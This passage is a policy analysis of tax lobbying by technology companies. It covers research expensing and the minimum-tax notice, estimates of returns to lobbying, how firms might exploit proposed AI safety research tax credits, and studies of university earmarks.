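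Lobbying disclosures do not divide spending by issue, so nobody outside the companies knows how much they spent on this campaign. Warren wrote that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Tesla had spent "over $63 million" in 2024 lobbying for tax breaks "that include" the research write-off. Her footnotes cite lobbying records for taxes in general, so the figure is not specific to the write-off. It may also include much lobbying unrelated to tax. Meta and Alphabet together reported about $43 million for all their federal lobbying in 2025, which suggests that $63 million is close to the five companies' entire lobbying budgets.

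### What four technology companies saved

The most widely quoted estimates of the gains come from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank that often criticises corporate tax breaks and that Bloomberg calls left-leaning. *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla made $315 billion in US profits in 2025 and paid 4.9% of that in federal income tax. Wamhoff and Gardner attribute $13.8 billion of the companies' savings that year to research expensing and $8.8 billion to research credits.

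The companies' accounts support parts of this. Meta reported $3.912 billion in research credits for 2025, which matches ITEP's figure of $3.9 billion. ITEP estimates that this is about a sixth of the credit's apparent annual cost nationwide. The $13.8 billion is harder to confirm because, as Wamhoff and Gardner acknowledge, companies do not disclose these savings consistently. Alphabet ended 2025 with about $24.8 billion of future tax savings on its books from research costs it had not yet deducted, only $1.1 billion less than a year earlier. Some of that may relate to foreign research, but Alphabet could still have many of its catch-up deductions left to take.

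Tax payments fell. Accounting Today's *Trump's tax cut delivers at least $65B windfall to corporations*, a Bloomberg analysis of company filings, reports that Amazon paid $2.8 billion in federal cash income taxes in 2025, after exceeding $7 billion in the previous two years. Meta's total cash taxes fell from $10.6 billion to $7.6 billion. Faster write-offs for equipment also contributed to savings like these, so the research provision does not explain the whole drop.

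Adding the $13.8 billion to the $8.8 billion would overstate what the campaign won. Companies could claim the research credit before the 2025 law and would have kept it without the law. The $13.8 billion is largely tax they would otherwise have saved in later years. At 5% interest, having that much money one year early is worth about $690 million. The benefit is larger for companies whose research spending keeps growing, because new deductions keep postponing the tax.

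### The case for the write-off

Supporters of immediate deduction argue that research is mostly an ordinary running cost. At least half of research spending goes to paying scientists and engineers, according to work cited by Cowx and colleagues. Between 2022 and 2024, a company could deduct a salesperson's salary immediately but had to spread the deduction for an engineer's salary over five years. Accounting rules generally treat research as an immediate expense. Wamhoff and Gardner reply that research creates knowledge with lasting value, so companies should arguably write off at least some of its cost gradually, as they do with other investments. They also question what counts as research, noting that the companies asking for the write-off included a brewery, a sausage business and a maker of casino games.

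The two sides also disagree about whether the delay reduced research. Warren argued that it did not, noting that Amazon's research spending rose by more than 30% in 2022 and Tesla's by more than 18%. But the companies might have spent even more under the old rule.

Cowx and colleagues made a better comparison, between companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, which were subject to the new rule, and those whose year ended in September, October or November, which were not yet subject to it. Research spending in the December group fell by about 4.5% relative to the other group. Among the most research-intensive companies, the fall was 11.6%, or $18 billion in total. Companies short of money cut research, while those with plenty of money largely kept their research going and cut share buybacks and capital investment instead. The average effect was no longer statistically significant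 when the researchers looked only at affected companies that had disclosed the change in their accounts, and the study covers only one year.

This evidence is compatible with Amazon's growth. It supports restoring the write-off for small or cash-poor firms much more strongly than for the technology companies with the largest savings. A rule that treated the two groups differently would have cost the government less, but the tax treatment of an engineer's salary would then have depended on the employer.

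The restored write-off is therefore a weak example of capture. Members of both parties wanted it, it revived a rule that had stood for almost 70 years, and even large companies had to lobby for three years to get it. The catch-up deductions are harder to defend, because a tax break in 2025 cannot encourage research that a company finished in 2023. But a refund could at least repair the damage to a firm like Zerbe's steel company.

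### A second chance at the Treasury

Large companies then ran into the corporate alternative minimum tax. Congress created it in 2022 to make companies with average annual profits above $1 billion pay at least 15% of the profits they report to shareholders, after certain adjustments. The catch-up deductions reduced taxable profits but not reported profits, because companies had generally recorded the research as a cost in their accounts when it took place.

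If a company has $10 billion of profit on both measures and $6 billion of leftover research deductions, claiming the deductions all at once reduces its taxable profit to $4 billion and its ordinary tax to $840 million. The minimum tax is 15% of $10 billion, so the company must pay $1.5 billion instead. If it could also subtract the $6 billion when calculating the minimum tax, the minimum would fall to $600 million and the company would pay only the $840 million.

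The National Association of Manufacturers asked Republicans to fix this while the 2025 bill was going through Congress, but its effort failed. Business lobbyists and Republican legislators then turned to the Treasury, according to Financial Planning's *Trump's corporate tax break worth $67B hits a snag*. The Chamber of Commerce, the National Foreign Trade Council and the Alliance for Competitive Taxation also sought relief.

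Tax experts disagreed about whether the Treasury could grant it. Congress had authorised the department to make adjustments needed to carry out the minimum tax, including those that prevent companies from counting an item twice or leaving it out. Rohit Kumar of PwC, whose clients had raised the problem with the firm, thought this authority was probably enough. Timothy Powell of Ernst & Young was less sure, because research costs might already have reduced the profits used for the minimum tax in earlier years. Subtracting them again could create the double counting that the adjustments were meant to prevent.

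In December 2025, Warren (2025) and eight other members of Congress urged the Treasury to refuse. They quoted Kyle Pomerleau of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, who opposed "an unlegislated tax cut". CPA Practice Advisor's *Democrats Tee Off on Possible Treasury Corporate Tax Move* also quotes him as saying that relief would not affect future investment and that there was little evidence Congress had overlooked the interaction.

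In February, the IRS's *Additional Interim Guidance Regarding the Application of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* (2026), known as Notice 2026-7, gave companies the change they wanted by letting them subtract their remaining deductions for pre-2025 domestic research when they calculate the minimum tax. The notice acknowledges that neither the statute nor the earlier proposed regulations provided an adjustment for research, and that commenters, whom it does not name, had asked for one.

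Meta (2025) took a charge of $15.93 billion after the July law passed, writing down the value of its future tax savings because it expected the minimum tax to limit how much of them it could use. After the notice, Meta (2026) recorded a tax benefit of $8.03 billion, which reversed about half of the charge. The chipmaker Qualcomm had taken a similar charge of $5.7 billion, and its head of tax had hoped that the Treasury would let the company reverse "a big portion" of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Eager for Treasury Fix on R&D Costs, Book-Income Tax* (2026).

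The notice comes closer than the restored write-off to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Businesses got the change from the Treasury after failing to get it from Congress. The relief covers only past spending, so the public got no additional research in return. The notice also fits a pattern. CBPP, a think tank critical of the changes, lists earlier guidance that exempted income of cryptocurrency, private equity and insurance companies in *Treasury Should Reject Lobbying Efforts to Further Weaken Corporate Minimum Tax*. In the Treasury's defence, Congress had given it wide discretion and had just passed a law meant to let companies claim the old deductions quickly. The administration also already favoured business tax cuts, so it might have acted with less prompting.

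Accounting Today's *IRS grants tech, pharma a tax break boost from Trump deduction* points out that the Treasury's guidance, issued as a notice, lacks the force of a regulation and that a later administration could rescind it. The Treasury plans to propose similar regulations, which would be harder to undo.

### Measuring the return on tax lobbying

The best-known estimate of what companies gain from tax lobbying concerns a different tax break. In 2004, Congress gave multinational companies a tax holiday on foreign profits they brought back to the United States, cutting the top rate from 35% to 5.25%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, found that companies that lobbied for the holiday saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

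The researchers could calculate the return on lobbying because companies disclosed how much money they brought home. The lower rate saved a company up to $297.5 million on each $1 billion. The researchers estimated that the companies that had lobbied saved about $62 billion in total, and divided this by the roughly $283 million those companies spent on lobbying. The drugmaker Eli Lilly, for example, spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to the University of Kansas's announcement, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009).

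The division attributes the whole saving to lobbying, which almost certainly did not produce all of it. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) explains that Congress was already looking for a use for the $50 billion or so it expected to save by repealing an export subsidy that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal. An election was also approaching, and politicians wanted to be seen creating jobs. Companies with the most money abroad had the most to gain and so the most reason to lobby, which means large savings would accompany heavy lobbying even if the lobbying had achieved little.

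Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two by estimating how much of each company's increase in lobbying during the Congress that passed the law was aimed at the holiday. They based the estimate on the politics of the member of Congress who had received the most money from the company in the past. A conservative member should need less persuading to cut taxes, but the member's ideology should not directly affect how much profit the company brings home. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million of tax savings, about a seventh of the earlier estimate. They think their figure is probably an upper bound.

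Even the $32 figure does not measure what one company would have to spend to get a tax cut, because the holiday was open to every eligible company, and 843 used it, whether or not they had lobbied. If any one company had not lobbied, it would probably have saved the same amount. Both studies also examine a campaign that succeeded, and companies gain nothing from the money they spend on failed campaigns. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (2009) that nobody knew whether the result was typical.

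The same problems would be worse for the research write-off. Dividing the $75 billion that Warren expected the five technology companies to gain by the $63 million of lobbying in her letter would give a gain of almost $1,200 per dollar spent. But the $63 million includes lobbying on other subjects and leaves out most of the other companies and trade groups in the campaign. Most of the $75 billion is also tax savings that the companies would have received anyway, a few years later.

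## Proposed tax credits for AI safety research

Frontier developers can already claim the ordinary research credit for some of their safety work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, and the law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel have each proposed an additional credit for safety research alone. Congress has adopted neither proposal, so nobody can observe how developers would use such a credit. But the proposals' wording and the history of the ordinary credit give a fair idea of which terms companies would try to influence.

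### What the proposals would pay for

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) released its plan, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, which argues that commercial pressure leads developers to neglect safety. Its main example is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team and disbanded the team less than a year later.

ARI's proposal would give developers a 25% credit for "qualifying investments in AI security research and responsible development" in eight areas. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings, and have a public Responsible Scaling Policy, a document setting out how it will assess and manage the dangers of its models. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult other agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal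 Trade Commission, on the definitions. The credit would expire after ten years, which would force Congress to review it.

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) starts from the claim that AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of times more on capability than on safety. It proposes a tax credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), a shorter essay, adds that the article includes attestation and audit mechanisms to separate real safety research from other work.

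The proposed credit is modeled on the US tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money when Congress created that credit in 1983, and that it worked by changing where they spent the next dollar. He expects a safety credit to do the same at AI companies.

The comparison is weaker on who decides what qualifies, because the Food and Drug Administration determines whether a drug is for a rare disease and no agency does anything similar for AI safety. In a review of a 2025 draft of the article, Narotzki reports that the professors acknowledged the lack of precise measures. They wanted to begin with broad but verifiable categories of spending, such as staff training, alignment research (making AI systems behave as intended) and testing against attacks, and refine them later. That is reasonable for a young field, but the ordinary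 research credit also began with a broad definition, and companies and the Treasury fought for years over the attempt to narrow it.

The 2025 draft was also harsher on developers. Its abstract, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, included escalating tax penalties for companies that did not comply. The published article's abstract keeps the recovery of past tax benefits but does not mention penalties. Nothing suggests that industry asked for the change, though Narotzki had listed lobbying against the penalties among the plan's likely obstacles.

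### The reception in Congress, and the proposers' backers

Axios reported that ARI would press Republicans to include its credit in the 2025 budget bill, in the hope that they would accept a financial incentive despite having almost no interest in regulating AI. The final law restored the research write-off but did not create a safety credit.

No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill based on either proposal by December 2026. Legislators have proposed AI-related credits for other purposes. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* describes one bill that would give employers a credit for 30% of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee, and another that would give a 50% credit for cybersecurity training.

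Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) does not take money from for-profit companies. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* names Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving among its supporters. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a two-year, $3 million grant to ARI. In a disclosure filed in October 2024, before it released the proposal, ARI reported a modest $230,000 in lobbying expenses (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024).

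ARI's president, Brad Carson, gives the group an indirect link to Anthropic. He co-founded Public First Action, a separate group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) has given Public First Action $40 million. The first donation came 11 months after ARI published its tax plan, so the donations are not evidence that Anthropic shaped the plan. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel both teach at the University of Alabama, and Arbel also co-directs the Center for Law & AI Risk.

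No frontier developer appears to have taken a public position on a safety research credit, but developers have asked for other measures. In September 2026, OpenAI called on Congress to require testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Anthropic wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine them, and block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

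These requests weaken one argument for a credit. Arbel wrote in April 2026 that positive incentives suited a period with little organised support for mandates and strong industry pressure against them. Five months later, one of the largest developers was publicly asking for mandates. Congress may still refuse to pass any, and his argument would then regain much of its strength.

### Reading the eight areas as a lobbyist would

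A developer's lobbyist would have good reason to try to shape the definitions in ARI's credit rather than oppose it. The table lists ordinary business activities that a company might try to fit into each area.

| Area | Ordinary work a company might claim |
|---|---|
| AI security | Protecting servers and customer accounts from hackers |
| Data privacy | Meeting privacy laws and business customers' contract terms |
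| AI alignment | Training a chatbot to follow instructions |
| AI safety | Making a product break down less often |
| Bias and fairness | Improving a model's answers in more languages |
| Human-AI collaboration | Redesigning a coding assistant |
| AI governance | Paying compliance and policy staff |
| Transparency | Showing customers how a product reached its answer |

Human-AI collaboration overlaps most with product work. ARI defines it as research on "effective human-AI interaction paradigms", a reasonable description of product design at any company that sells an AI assistant. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a later explainer by ARI's Iskandar Haykel, broadens fairness to include methods for ensuring that "all users enjoy comparable benefits". A developer could cite that phrase to claim the cost of improving its model's Hindi, which would also help it win customers in India.

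Alignment is the area where safety work is hardest to separate from commercial work. Training a model to do what people want can make it safer, and it also makes the model worth paying for, so an engineer may not be able to say which purpose a week of work served. Research into a model's internal workings, which falls under transparency, is easier to separate because developers sell less of it.

Haykel calls the approach "expansive". Safety researchers keep inventing new methods, so a narrow list could exclude the most useful work of the next decade. But if a broad list also covers most of what a developer already does, much of the public money will go to existing work.

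The phrase "investments in AI security research and responsible development" is easier for a lobbyist to interpret broadly. The ordinary research credit covers costs such as wages, supplies and rented computing, but not equipment purchases. A developer could argue that "investments" include the chips it buys for safety tests, and that "responsible development" covers work that is not research. ARI also does not ask for anything like the discovery test that the Treasury abandoned, so a company could claim the credit for techniques that all its competitors already use.

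ARI says its credit would "complement existing R&D incentives" but doesn't explain whether a company could claim both credits for the same work. If it could, a developer above the ordinary credit's baseline might earn credits of 25% and 14% on the same extra dollar, or 39 cents in total. The sponsors of the AI training bill avoided this problem by barring companies from claiming several tax benefits for the same expenses.

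### What could stay unpublished

The publication requirement is one of the better parts of ARI's plan. It would let the public see the research it helped fund, and outsiders could judge the quality of the work. ARI makes publication "subject to appropriate security considerations and redaction protocols". Some such exception is necessary, because a paper explaining exactly how to make a model help with a cyberattack would be dangerous.

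ARI does not say who would decide what is appropriate. A developer could withhold its attack methods for good reason, then withhold the success rates on the grounds that they would show criminals which model to target. It could also call its training methods a security matter, though its rivals would be most interested in them. The developer might then publish only a short paper saying that it had tested its model and made improvements.

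Haykel leaves the publication standards to the authorities that implement the credit, so a company would have another chance to influence those standards after the statute passed. The company would want to know whether it had to publish failed experiments, how soon a paper had to appear, and whether one paper could support a claim for several projects.

The required safety policy favours established companies too. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already published such policies, so the condition would add little work for them, while a smaller developer would have to write one before it could claim. ARI lists topics that a policy must cover, such as human oversight and incident response, but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A developer could weaken its commitments and still cover every topic. The policy requirement fits Stigler's expectation that established firms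 care about terms that suit companies like them, although a small firm could copy much of a larger one's policy.

ARI's proposal is only two pages long, and congressional staff would fill many of these gaps. They would consult developers, among others.

### Who would check the claims

Under ARI's plan, the Treasury and IRS "may consult" NIST and the Federal Trade Commission but would not have to. ARI does not propose that anyone approve projects in advance, so a company would presumably decide for itself what qualified and face, at most, a later IRS audit, as with the ordinary credit. Narotzki points out that tax authorities may lack the expertise to evaluate claims about AI.

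Arbel's attestation mechanism could bring in that expertise, depending on who does the attesting. A developer that chose and paid its own attester would have influence over it. A public body could be more independent, but would have to recruit from a small field where developers employ many of the specialists. His essay mentions an attestation body that would also keep a public ranking of companies' safety achievements, but does not specify who would run or pay for the body.

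An attester would also need evidence. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), an automatically generated summary on Arbel's website, lists detailed safety records and emerging industry benchmarks among the draft's suggestions. A benchmark is a standard set of tests that produces a score. Industry benchmarks would save the IRS from inventing its own, but they would give developers a say in how the IRS measures success.

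*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks largely tracked models' general capabilities. For example, a larger model may do better on a test of truthfulness because it knows more facts. A developer could therefore present the cost of building a more capable model as spending on safety and cite the higher score as evidence.

That research covered models and benchmarks from 2024, which are now old, and not every benchmark had the problem. In 2026, Arbel still called the difficulty of separating safety from capability the most serious objection to subsidising safety research. An attester could reduce the problem by checking whether a model's safety score had risen more than its general improvement would predict. Someone would have to run that comparison for every benchmark a company relied on, and repeat it as models changed.

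### Renaming $60 million of existing work

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on qualifying safety research in the year before the credit begins and reports $180 million the next year. Of the $80 million increase, $20 million is new safety research and $60 million is existing product work under a new name. If the credit is 25% of the increase, the developer receives $20 million, including $15 million for the renamed work and $5 million for the new research.

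The developer's baseline for the following year is now $180 million. If it increases its real research by another $20 million and keeps the old work under its new name, it reports $200 million and earns $5 million, the same amount it would have earned without any renaming. The higher baseline stops the developer from collecting the $15 million again but does not reverse the original gain. To gain another $15 million, the developer has to rename another $60 million of work, and the eight areas are broad enough to give it many options.

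ARI's wording also allows a much larger credit, because the plan requires spending to exceed the previous year's but does not clearly limit the credit to the excess. Haykel applies the 25% rate to all $40 million that an imaginary developer, Matrix, spends on qualifying research. The table compares the two readings, with real research growing by $20 million a year.

| | Reported spending | Credit on the increase | Credit on all spending |
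|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no renaming | $120 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Year 1, with renaming | $180 million | $20 million | $45 million |
| Year 2, no renaming | $140 million | $5 million | $35 million |
| Year 2, with renaming | $200 million | $5 million | $50 million |

If the credit applies to all qualifying spending, renaming earns the developer $15 million every year for as long as its total keeps rising. The public also pays a great deal for research the developer was already doing. Without renaming, it would pay $30 million in the first year to a company that had added $20 million of research.

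Haykel's example is also ambiguous about whether Matrix would receive a credit or a deduction. He calls its $10 million a "tax-exempt portion" of its income. Exempting that much income would work like a deduction and save the company only $2.1 million. The wording is probably just loose, since the rest of the plan describes a credit. A company's lobbyist would press Congress to specify a credit in the law.

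Congress could prevent much of the gain from renaming by copying a rule from the ordinary research credit, under which companies must define research the same way for past years as for the current one. The developer would have to add the $60 million to its earlier spending, raising the first baseline from $100 million to $160 million. A credit on the increase would then fall to $5 million, the correct amount. The rule would not help if the credit applied to all spending. It would also be hard to enforce at the start, because developers have had no reason to keep separate accounts of safety research and would reconstruct the first baseline themselves.

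A baseline that depends on a single year also rewards uneven spending. A developer that spends $120 million every year gets no credit for increased spending. If it alternates between $100 million and $140 million, it spends the same amount over time but earns a $10 million credit every second year. Averaging the baseline over several years, as the most widely used version of the ordinary credit does, makes this less profitable.

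### Would a developer bother?

Arbel doubts that gaming would be a serious problem. He argues that developers already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. Doing so would also risk their reputations.

He is probably right about elaborate schemes, since a company that spends billions of dollars on more capable models doesn't need to set up a sham safety project to get another $15 million for them. But a company can rename projects without a scheme and without moving any money. The tax department asks managers which projects could fit the eight areas, and a consultant writes up the claim. If that costs $1.5 million, the developer still gains $13.5 million. The claim may even be legal where the wording is broad enough.

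The risk to a developer's reputation depends on somebody finding out. Tax returns are confidential, and a published paper would not show which salaries the company had charged to the project. Arbel's argument would be much stronger if each company's claims were disclosed by project.

Experience with the ordinary research credit also counts against his argument. GAO found that a substantial share of the credit rewarded research that companies would have done anyway. Large technology companies evidently think the credit is worth claiming.

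There is some tension in Arbel's position as well, because a subsidy too small to be worth gaming may also be too small to change what a company researches. He could reply that it only needs to tip close decisions, such as whether the next group of engineers joins the safety team. That would be plausible if the research director making the decision received the money. But in a large company the saving may appear only in the central tax accounts, where the people best placed to respond to it are the ones who prepare the claim.

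Arbel accepts elsewhere in the essay that companies can, in principle, game tax credits. This is one reason he also proposes awards and public rankings, which he thinks are harder to fake.

### Developers that owe no tax

A credit that only reduces tax is worth most to a company with a large tax bill. Alphabet and Meta, which saved billions of dollars through research tax breaks in 2025, could probably use a safety credit quickly. A developer that owes no tax would have to save it for later. The ordinary research credit lets companies carry unused amounts forward for up to 20 years, according to Compute Law Blog.

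OpenAI is far from needing to reduce its tax. It lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to a letter from Senator Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic is much closer to profit. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion for the same quarter, after an operating profit in the second quarter.

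These are accounting results, and taxable profit can differ substantially. Even after a company becomes profitable, it can use past losses to cancel up to 80% of its taxable profit each year. A developer with $1 billion in taxable profit and enough past losses would pay tax on only $200 million, and would owe $42 million. Ordinary research credits saved from earlier years might offset much of that bill, leaving little for a safety credit to reduce.

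Waiting reduces the credit's value. At 5% interest, a $20 million credit that a developer cannot use for five years is worth about $15.7 million today. A company with a profitable advertising business could use the credit sooner, so it would get more help than an unprofitable company doing identical safety research.

Loss-making developers would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for a refundable credit, which the government pays in cash when a company owes no tax. Haykel has raised the idea in a footnote, along with credits that companies could transfer or trade. If the credit were transferable, a developer might sell its $20 million credit to a profitable company for, say, $18.6 million.

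A fair argument for refundability is that safety research is no less valuable when a loss-making company does it. A refundable credit could also help small safety companies that have no profits. But it would let companies that relabel other work as safety research benefit immediately, when they might otherwise wait years, and the government would be sending cash for work it could not easily verify. A cap on each company's refund would limit the cost while still covering most small firms.

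### OpenAI's request to widen the chip credit

OpenAI has asked the US government to broaden a tax credit, though not for safety research. In an October 2025 letter, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to work with Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which subsidises semiconductor factories. He proposed that it also cover AI data centres, AI server production, electrical grid components and the rest of the chip supply chain (Lehane, 2025).

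Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit* gives the credit as 25%, while Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gives it as 35%. The July 2025 tax law raised the rate from 25% to 35% for facilities that enter service after 2025. At the higher rate, every $1 billion of newly eligible spending would earn $350 million, more than 17 times the credit in the renaming example. Companies that owe no tax can take the chip credit in cash, so a loss-making developer would not have to wait for profits.

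Lehane argued that a wider credit would lower the cost of capital, reduce the risk of early investment and help the United States compete with China. He wrote in his letter that more than $400 billion of investment was planned over three years at six sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. OpenAI would not necessarily receive the credit on all of that, since its partners also build and own data centres. Tom's Hardware notes that Lehane did not ask for direct subsidies to OpenAI and that the changes could benefit the wider industry. OpenAI could still gain through cheaper computing.

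Warren objected in November 2025 that Congress had created the credit to bring semiconductor supply chains back to the United States, and that OpenAI wanted to repurpose it to subsidise data centres. She feared that taxpayers would bear the risk while executives and investors took the gains. She also asked the White House for the dates, participants and a summary of any meetings with AI companies about federal support.

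The letter is clear evidence of lobbying over an eligibility definition, but not of capture. OpenAI made its request in a public consultation, and people disagree about whether cheaper data centres would serve the public interest. Congress wrote the credit's current limits into law, so Tom's Hardware expects that extending it to data centres would need legislation. ARI's proposal would let the Treasury and IRS set the definitions for a safety credit, so a developer could seek a similar extension of that credit without a vote in Congress.

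## University earmarks in the US Congress

An earmark goes to a recipient that legislators name, unlike a tax credit, which goes to every company that meets its legal definition. US universities have lobbied for research earmarks since the late 1970s. Public documents list the amounts, so economists have estimated how much funding the lobbying secured. Both chambers of Congress now bar companies from receiving earmarks, so a frontier developer has to seek influence through another recipient's earmark or through the budget of a whole programme.

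### From a request to a line in a bill

The House now calls earmarks Community Project Funding (CPF), and the Senate calls them Congressionally Directed Spending. To seek one in the House, a university first applies to its local representative's office. Each member can send 20 requests to the Appropriations Committee, which writes the annual spending bills. Rep. Friedman's office tells applicants in its *FY27 CPF Resource Guide* (2026) that it will receive far more requests than it can send. The committee decides which requests to fund. Congress then names the recipient in the spending act or its accompanying explanatory statement, according to GAO's *Community Project Funding/Congressionally Directed Spending* (2026). The White House budget office releases the money to an agency, which often passes it on as a grant. The money usually comes out of a larger sum for the same agency, so earmarks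 leave less for competitive grants unless Congress adds funds to cover them.

Legislators and their staff choose which university receives the money, so scientists never score its proposal against others. The House tells its subcommittees to reject projects that don't merit public money, according to the *TX-34 FY2027 Appropriations Guide* (2026) from Rep. Gonzalez's office, but they use the same process to judge clinics, roads and laboratories. The funding agency still checks paperwork and monitors spending, but it rarely stops a project. GAO estimates that about 1% of projects from fiscal years 2022 to 2024 are not going ahead, in some cases because the recipient declined the money.

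Academic earmarking grew rapidly after Tufts University hired two lobbyists, Kenneth Schlossberg and Gerald Cassidy, to find money for a centre on nutrition and ageing. They turned the idea into a business and others copied them, as de Figueiredo and Silverman (2002) recount in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*. Academic earmarks grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001, almost 10% of federal funding for university research.

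Leading universities objected to earmarks early on. In 1983, after Columbia University and the Catholic University of America had each won $5 million for new research buildings, the Association of American Universities called for a moratorium, but nobody enforced it. The association's president later said in *More colleges fish for funds*, a Christian Science Monitor article, that universities had an incentive to seek earmarks once they saw others getting them. George Stigler had similarly predicted in 1971 that the top universities would lose much of their share of federal research money because they had no way to exclude other claimants.

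### What a dollar of lobbying bought

De Figueiredo and Silverman chose to study universities because this avoids several problems that weaken most studies of lobbying. An earmark has a named recipient and an exact value. Universities cannot fund political action committees, so the effect of lobbying isn't mixed with that of campaign donations, and nearly all of their lobbying at the time was for earmarks. They combined lobbying disclosures for 1997 to 1999 with the earmarks that 2,382 institutions received. The institutions that lobbied spent an average of $125,726 a year and received $1.92 million.

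Dividing the second number by the first gives about $15 per dollar, but like the $220 estimate for the tax holiday, this figure attributes the whole gain to lobbying. The researchers needed differences in lobbying that were unrelated to a university's chances of success.

The researchers used universities' overhead rates to test whether lobbying brings larger earmarks. When the government pays for $100 of research, it adds a percentage for buildings and administration, so a university with a 50% rate receives another $50. Rates ranged from 8% to 85%. A high rate makes an earmark more valuable to the university and leaves it more money for lobbyists. But universities negotiate their rates with government agencies, and legislators are unlikely to know them, so the rates are unlikely to affect earmarks except through lobbying. The researchers first used the rates to predict each university's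 lobbying spending, then tested whether universities with higher predicted spending received larger earmarks. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) presents this method as a model for other lobbying research.

A university's return on lobbying depended on whether its senators or House member sat on an appropriations committee. If none did, the return was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lobbying universities received an average of $11 to $17 for each dollar they spent on lobbying if they had a senator on the committee, and $20 to $36 if they had a House member on it. One version of the model predicts that an otherwise average university spending $125,726 on lobbying would get an earmark of $110,000 with no committee member, $1.6 million with a senator on the committee and $2.9 million with a House member.

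These are averages over all the money a university spent on lobbying, and the last dollar brought in much less. The main model assumes that earmarks rise with the logarithm of lobbying, so the first few thousand dollars account for most of the gain. If the gain is *b* × ln(*L*), where *L* is lobbying spending and *b* measures how strongly earmarks respond, the average return is *b* × ln(*L*) ÷ *L*, while one more dollar brings in only *b* ÷ *L*. The average is therefore ln(*L*) times the return on an extra dollar, or almost 12 times at $125,726. The researchers estimate that an extra dollar returned $1.00 for universities with a senator on the committee and $1.29 for those with a House member on it, which would mean that universities stopped at about the point where more lobbying would bring in no more than it cost.

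The published article, *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (2006), reports the results as percentages. For a university with a House member on the committee, 10% more lobbying brings 2.8% more in earmarks. With a senator on the committee, it brings 3.5% more. These percentages can be roughly converted to dollars using the draft's averages. Ten percent more lobbying costs $12,573, and 2.8% of $1.92 million in earmarks is $53,760, so each extra dollar of lobbying brings about $4.30 with a House member and, by the same method, about $5.30 with a senator. These figures are close to the one the economist Alan Krueger gave in a newspaper column before the article was published. He reported a return of more than $4.50 per extra dollar with a committee member and $1.56 without one, according to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005).

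| | No committee member | Senator on committee | House member on committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return per dollar, 2002 draft | near zero | $11–$17 | $20–$36 |
| Return on an extra dollar, 2002 draft | near zero | $1.00 | $1.29 |
| Return on an extra dollar, converted from 2006 | small or zero | about $5.30 | about $4.30 |

The estimate appears to fall between the two versions mostly because one figure is an average and the other is the return on an extra dollar. On the same measure, the estimate rose, probably because the researchers revised their model. The draft had already shown how much the result depended on the shape of the curve. When the researchers replaced the logarithm with a straight line, on which every dollar brings the same return, having a committee member added roughly $12 to $14 for each dollar.

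### How far to trust the estimates

The importance of committee membership is the firmest result, because it held under every change to the model. Some individual cases support it too. North Carolina's earmarks halved in 1999 after Senator Lauch Faircloth lost his seat and the state lost its place on the committee, even though its universities lobbied more. In Arizona, the average university's earmarks rose by 41% when Senator Jon Kyl joined the committee. But Arkansas's earmarks grew after its senator left the committee.

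The size of the return is less certain. The House effect fell by about 60% when the researchers left out California, Illinois and Massachusetts, which contained the most extreme cases. Overhead rates may also reflect how much laboratory space a university has, and legislators might favour universities with large laboratories. The researchers reduced this problem by accounting for medical schools, doctoral programmes and department rankings, but they couldn't rule it out.

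The draft also used each university's lobbying in the previous year to predict its current lobbying, reasoning that every budget cycle starts afresh. That reasoning is questionable because the draft cites a lobbying firm's marketing material that gives the cycle as one to two years. If winning an earmark can take two years, last year's lobbying could directly affect this year's award. Dropping the previous year's lobbying as a predictor roughly doubled the estimates, which remained statistically significant.

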